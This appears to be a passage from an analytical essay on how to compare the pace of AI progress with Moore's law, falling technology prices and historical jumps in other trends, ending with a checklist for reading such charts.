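In all four comparisons, both series should be records or both should be typical values. Epoch AI's estimate of AI chip performance per dollar, for example, is an average over all the chips customers bought in a quarter, and some chips on sale, such as one of Google's, offer more per dollar than that average. Comparing this average with the cheapest AI model of each quarter would mix a typical value with a record.

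Effort should have grown at a similar rate in both fields, or the comparison should correct for the difference, since more attempts can raise a record even if attempts don't improve on average. Neither series should be close to a ceiling. The periods compared should not have been chosen for their slopes. The measured pace of the ECI record in 2026 varied more than tenfold depending on the months chosen, so a writer who can choose the months can support almost any claim about the pace of progress. A rule fixed in advance, such as using the first ten years after a technology went on sale, removes most of that freedom.

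### Time horizons and Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a leading chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 41 percent a year. METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is an increase of 2^(12/3.6), or about tenfold, a year. AI appears to be improving almost 7 times as fast as chips did if we compare doubling times, but 22 times as fast if we compare annual growth rates (900 percent and 41 percent).

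Both growth rates are valid, since working time and transistor counts each have a true zero, but "improving" refers to neither minutes nor transistors. If the improvement we care about is proportional to the measured quantity raised to some power k, its doubling time is the measured doubling time divided by k. For example, one could count the transistors along one edge of a chip instead of over its whole area. If chip size is constant, k is one half, so for the same chips the edge count doubles every four years instead of every two, growing by 19 percent a year.

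For the time horizon, nobody knows what the exponent k should be, or whether raising to a power is the right conversion. The same progress that looks like tenfold growth in hours is a gain of about 20 percentage points a year on METR's tasks. A comparison with chips can't show which description to use, because that depends on the disputed question of which vertical axis is right for AI.

The two trends also fail to meet the common conditions, most clearly on effort. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Over the last few years, AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives about 3.4, close to the growth in costs, so developers got most of their extra computing power by spending more. Chipmakers' costs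 also rose from one generation to the next, but they did not more than triple every year.

Progress in AI also depends on progress in chips, because developers train AI models on them. The AI trend therefore already includes the chip trend, along with everything that developers added to it. The two trends also cover different periods: the 3.6-month doubling time describes a few years that began with an acceleration, whereas Moore's law describes decades, including periods of slow progress.

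At the current pace, the length of the longest task that a model completes half the time grows from one hour to eight hours in about 11 months. At the pace of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip takes six years to grow eightfold. Anyone planning a product around either quantity can use these figures directly, but can't infer from them which technology is improving faster.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

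A comparison is more reliable if it holds performance fixed and measures the price of achieving it. Money has a true zero and means the same in both technologies, so percentage changes in price are comparable. Performance needs only an ordinal scale. If someone rescaled a benchmark so that 75 percent became 4,000 points, the same models would pass the threshold, and the cheapest would cost the same.

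For Epoch AI, Roodman and Luke Emberson tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks over three years (*The plunging price of thought*, Roodman 2026). The benchmarks covered mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The price of a fixed score fell by about 47 percent a quarter. At that rate, the price after a year is about 8 percent of the original (0.53^4), a fall of about 13-fold.

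The study compares AI with four older technologies. The period of each series comes from Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*, and the ratios come from Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. The halving times in the last column follow from those ratios.

| Technology | Period | AI's price fell faster by a factor of | Time for the price to halve |
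|---|---|---|---|
| AI, at a fixed benchmark score | 2021–26 | | 3.2 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–22 | 4 | 13 months |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 6 | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 18 | 4.9 years |
| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 54 | 15 years |

"Four times faster" here means AI's price halves four times as often. For comparison, battery prices fell about 100-fold in 33 years, or by half every five years, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026).

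The price of reaching a given score fell at different rates on different benchmarks, from 7- to 10-fold a year on puzzles based on games to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. It fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when models had just reached the score, but at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. At 4.7-fold a year, the price still halves more than twice as often as the price of DNA sequencing did, though no longer four times as often.

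The price in their best-known example also fell faster than their average. A reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science, for $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year.

Other estimates of how fast AI prices fall vary widely. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. An earlier Epoch AI study of inference prices found falls of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score it held fixed. But even at 5-fold a year, the price halves about every five months, much faster than the average rate for any of the four older technologies over its whole period.

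### What the price comparison leaves open

The comparison uses each technology's whole period, and these periods differ greatly in length. The AI series covers five years, and TechSpot notes that the measurements begin in 2023, with the earlier part estimated from other research and extrapolated trends. The electricity series covers 81 years. A five-year run of fast progress is much easier to find than an 80-year one, so it would be fairer to compare AI with the fastest five years of each older technology, or with its first five years on the market. The computing series also stops in 2001, and the electricity series in 1973. The headline's "any other transformative technology" refers only to these four.

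Prices depend partly on sellers' decisions. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, or fivefold. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents the cut as passing on savings from more efficient operation. If so, the technology did improve, but the date of the cut reflects when OpenAI chose to pass on the savings.

Nils Lehr argued in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that AI companies subsidise their users with investors' money, and that including the losses would make the curve much flatter. But a subsidy affects the rate only if the share of costs it covers changes. If companies had charged their full costs three years ago and now charged only half, costs would still have fallen about 10-fold a year. If they now charged only a tenth, the fall would be 6-fold a year. Subsidies could explain AI's whole lead over DNA sequencing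 only if costs were now several hundred times prices.

The prices are for running a model. They include training costs, which have been rising quickly, only to the extent that sellers recover them. Including development costs in full would change the price level a lot, as with the early atomic bombs. It would change the rate at which prices change less, because sellers spread a popular model's training cost over a huge number of answers.

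Better chips account for only a small part of the fall. Chip performance per dollar improved by 49 percent a year, which alone would have cut prices by a third each year. That leaves a further 9-fold fall to explain. Gundlach and colleagues divide the causes into hardware, better algorithms and market forces such as competition, and only the first two are improvements in technology.

None of these corrections removes the weakness of the benchmark itself. People bought electricity for the work it did, and a kilowatt-hour did the same work in 1973 as in 1892, but nobody buys answers to GPQA Diamond. Because of tuning or leaked questions, a small, cheap model can match an older, expensive one on the test and still be worse at everything else. When that happens, the measured price falls faster than the price of equally good AI. Researchers could check for this by giving both models a new test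 written after both had finished training. If the cheap model still matches the expensive one, the fall in price applies beyond the original benchmark.

The measured rate of price decline seems to depend on the benchmark. The price of reaching a fixed score on FrontierMath barely moved between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. The lowest price so far is a record series, so long plateaus and sudden drops are expected, but they make a rate estimated from any single benchmark unreliable. The conference version of *The Price of Progress* found a considerable fall in price on GPQA Diamond but an uncertain one on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software and so is closer to paid work.

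Mira, another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, made a similar point about work in general. Finishing an open-ended task requires retries, checks and a person's approval, as well as the model's answer. Suppose a task takes $1 of AI and $20 of an employee's time for checking. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI lowers the total cost by 4 percent, from $21 to $20.08. The customer saves a lot only if the AI also becomes reliable enough to need less checking.

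A customer who always wants the best model may see no saving. The conference version of *The Price of Progress* also reports that the cost of running benchmarks has stayed flat or risen, because new models do more computation per question. This is compatible with a 13-fold fall in the price of a fixed level of performance, because the best model's performance keeps rising.

Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and consider their figures reasonably representative but not exact. That seems right. The study is good evidence that the price of passing these tests has fallen faster than the prices of electricity, batteries, computing and DNA sequencing did over the periods shown. The price of useful AI work has probably fallen more slowly than the price of passing the tests.

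### Past jumps as a starting estimate for AI

Researchers also use comparisons with older technologies to judge how likely AI is to advance suddenly. AI Impacts collected its 38 trends for this purpose. Researchers can start with how often other technologies jumped, then adjust for what is known about AI.

Comparing AI records with records in other technologies is useful because people who reason only from the details of AI have little to check their conclusions against. The historical figures at least show that large jumps are not normal. AI Impacts found that 1.4 percent of new data points were robust jumps of more than a century's worth of progress, and that such jumps supplied 14 percent of the progress in an average trend. The other 86 percent came in smaller or less clear-cut steps. Since AI Impacts treats its counts as a loose upper bound, the true frequency is probably lower.

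The estimated chance of a large robust jump in AI depends heavily on whether the historical rate is measured per year or per data point. AI Impacts also gives a yearly rate of 0.001 such jumps per trend, which implies about a 1 percent chance of one in the next decade. But reasoning models have been setting ECI records about seven times a year, and at that pace the rate of 1.4 percent per data point implies a 63 percent chance over a decade. Both rates come from the same history. The yearly rate includes centuries of ancient history with poor data, while the estimate based on data points rises whenever a company splits an advance into several releases.

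A jump of two or three years' progress would be enough to upset most plans for AI, so it is also more useful to ask about jumps of that size than about jumps of a century. At 14 ECI points a year, a century's progress would be 1,400 points, or 70 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. AI Impacts did not count jumps of less than ten years' progress, so its figures don't show how common these smaller jumps are in fast-moving fields.

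One objection is that the selection of trends distorts the estimate in ways nobody can correct. AI Impacts searched for abrupt graphs, which favoured technologies with a dramatic first version, and its sample has no trends for mobile phones or computer hardware. If AI develops gradually, as those technologies did, the sample omits most of the relevant history. AI Impacts also followed some trends for only a short time and may have missed jumps outside that period, which would make the estimate too low.

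The arbitrary scales are a more serious problem. The size of a jump depends on the scale and the assumed curve, so the number of jumps above a threshold does too. The Great Eastern, for example, was either 400 or 11 years ahead of the trend, depending on such choices. Critics of the whole approach add that trends in explosives gave no indication of how powerful an atomic bomb would be, whereas physicists who knew the energy released by splitting uranium could calculate it. They would rather study how AI works than count old jumps. This is good advice where such a calculation exists, but there is nothing comparable for AI yet, so for now a rough historical rate is better than none.

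AI may also speed up its own development. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 had helped make itself cheaper to run, whereas a larger ship does not design the next ship. Some earlier technologies did have similar feedback. Engineers use old computers to design new ones, for example, and Moore's law still stayed remarkably smooth. The feedback could be much stronger if AI does most of the research.

Even strong feedback can begin without a jump. Suppose that the time horizon takes 3.6 months to double, and that each doubling then takes 10 percent less time than the one before. After one year the horizon has grown about 14-fold, compared with 10-fold without feedback, a difference that could easily fall within METR's margins of error. After two years it has grown about 1,400-fold, compared with 100-fold. The formula predicts infinite growth after three years, so something would have to slow the process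 before then. Because each doubling is only slightly faster than the last, a list of past jumps does not help estimate how likely such a process is.

Past jump rates are therefore useful mainly against overconfidence. A third of the 38 trends contained a large and robust jump, which is too many to be certain that AI won't leap ahead, but anyone certain that it will would need to explain why AI would differ from most of the trends. This history doesn't support a probability precise to the nearest percent.

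### A checklist for published charts

These questions apply to any chart that compares AI with another technology.

1. **What does the vertical axis measure, and does it have a true zero?** Without one, ignore percentage growth and doubling times.
2. **Would the claim survive if the axis became logarithmic, or stopped being logarithmic?** Claims about dates and lags will. If a claim about acceleration doesn't, look for a reason to prefer the scale on the chart.
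3. **Do both lines measure something that people want in the same way?** Prices usually pass. If the units differ, read each line as a statement about its own quantity only.
4. **Are both lines records, or both typical values?** If one is the best product and the other an average, the gap between them may be an artefact.
5. **How much did effort grow on each side?** Look for spending, computing power or the number of attempts. If the chart omits them, don't assume that the faster line will stay faster.
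6. **Is either line close to its maximum?** A test that the best models nearly pass will show a slowdown whatever the models do.
7. **Who chose the start and end dates, and by what rule?** Move each by a year and see whether the conclusion holds. Compare periods of similar length.
8. **Did the test, the rules or the method of scoring change along the way?** If a bend in the line coincides with such a change, suspect the change first.
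9. **Which technologies are missing?** "Faster than any other" means faster than the ones somebody plotted.
10. **How large are the margins of error?** If the difference between the lines would fit inside them, there may be no difference.
11. **For a jump in years, which curve did the author extend?** Ask for the result under at least one other plausible curve.
12. **For a benchmark, has anyone checked the result on new questions or real work?** If not, replace "AI" in the chart's title with the name of the benchmark and see whether the claim is still interesting.
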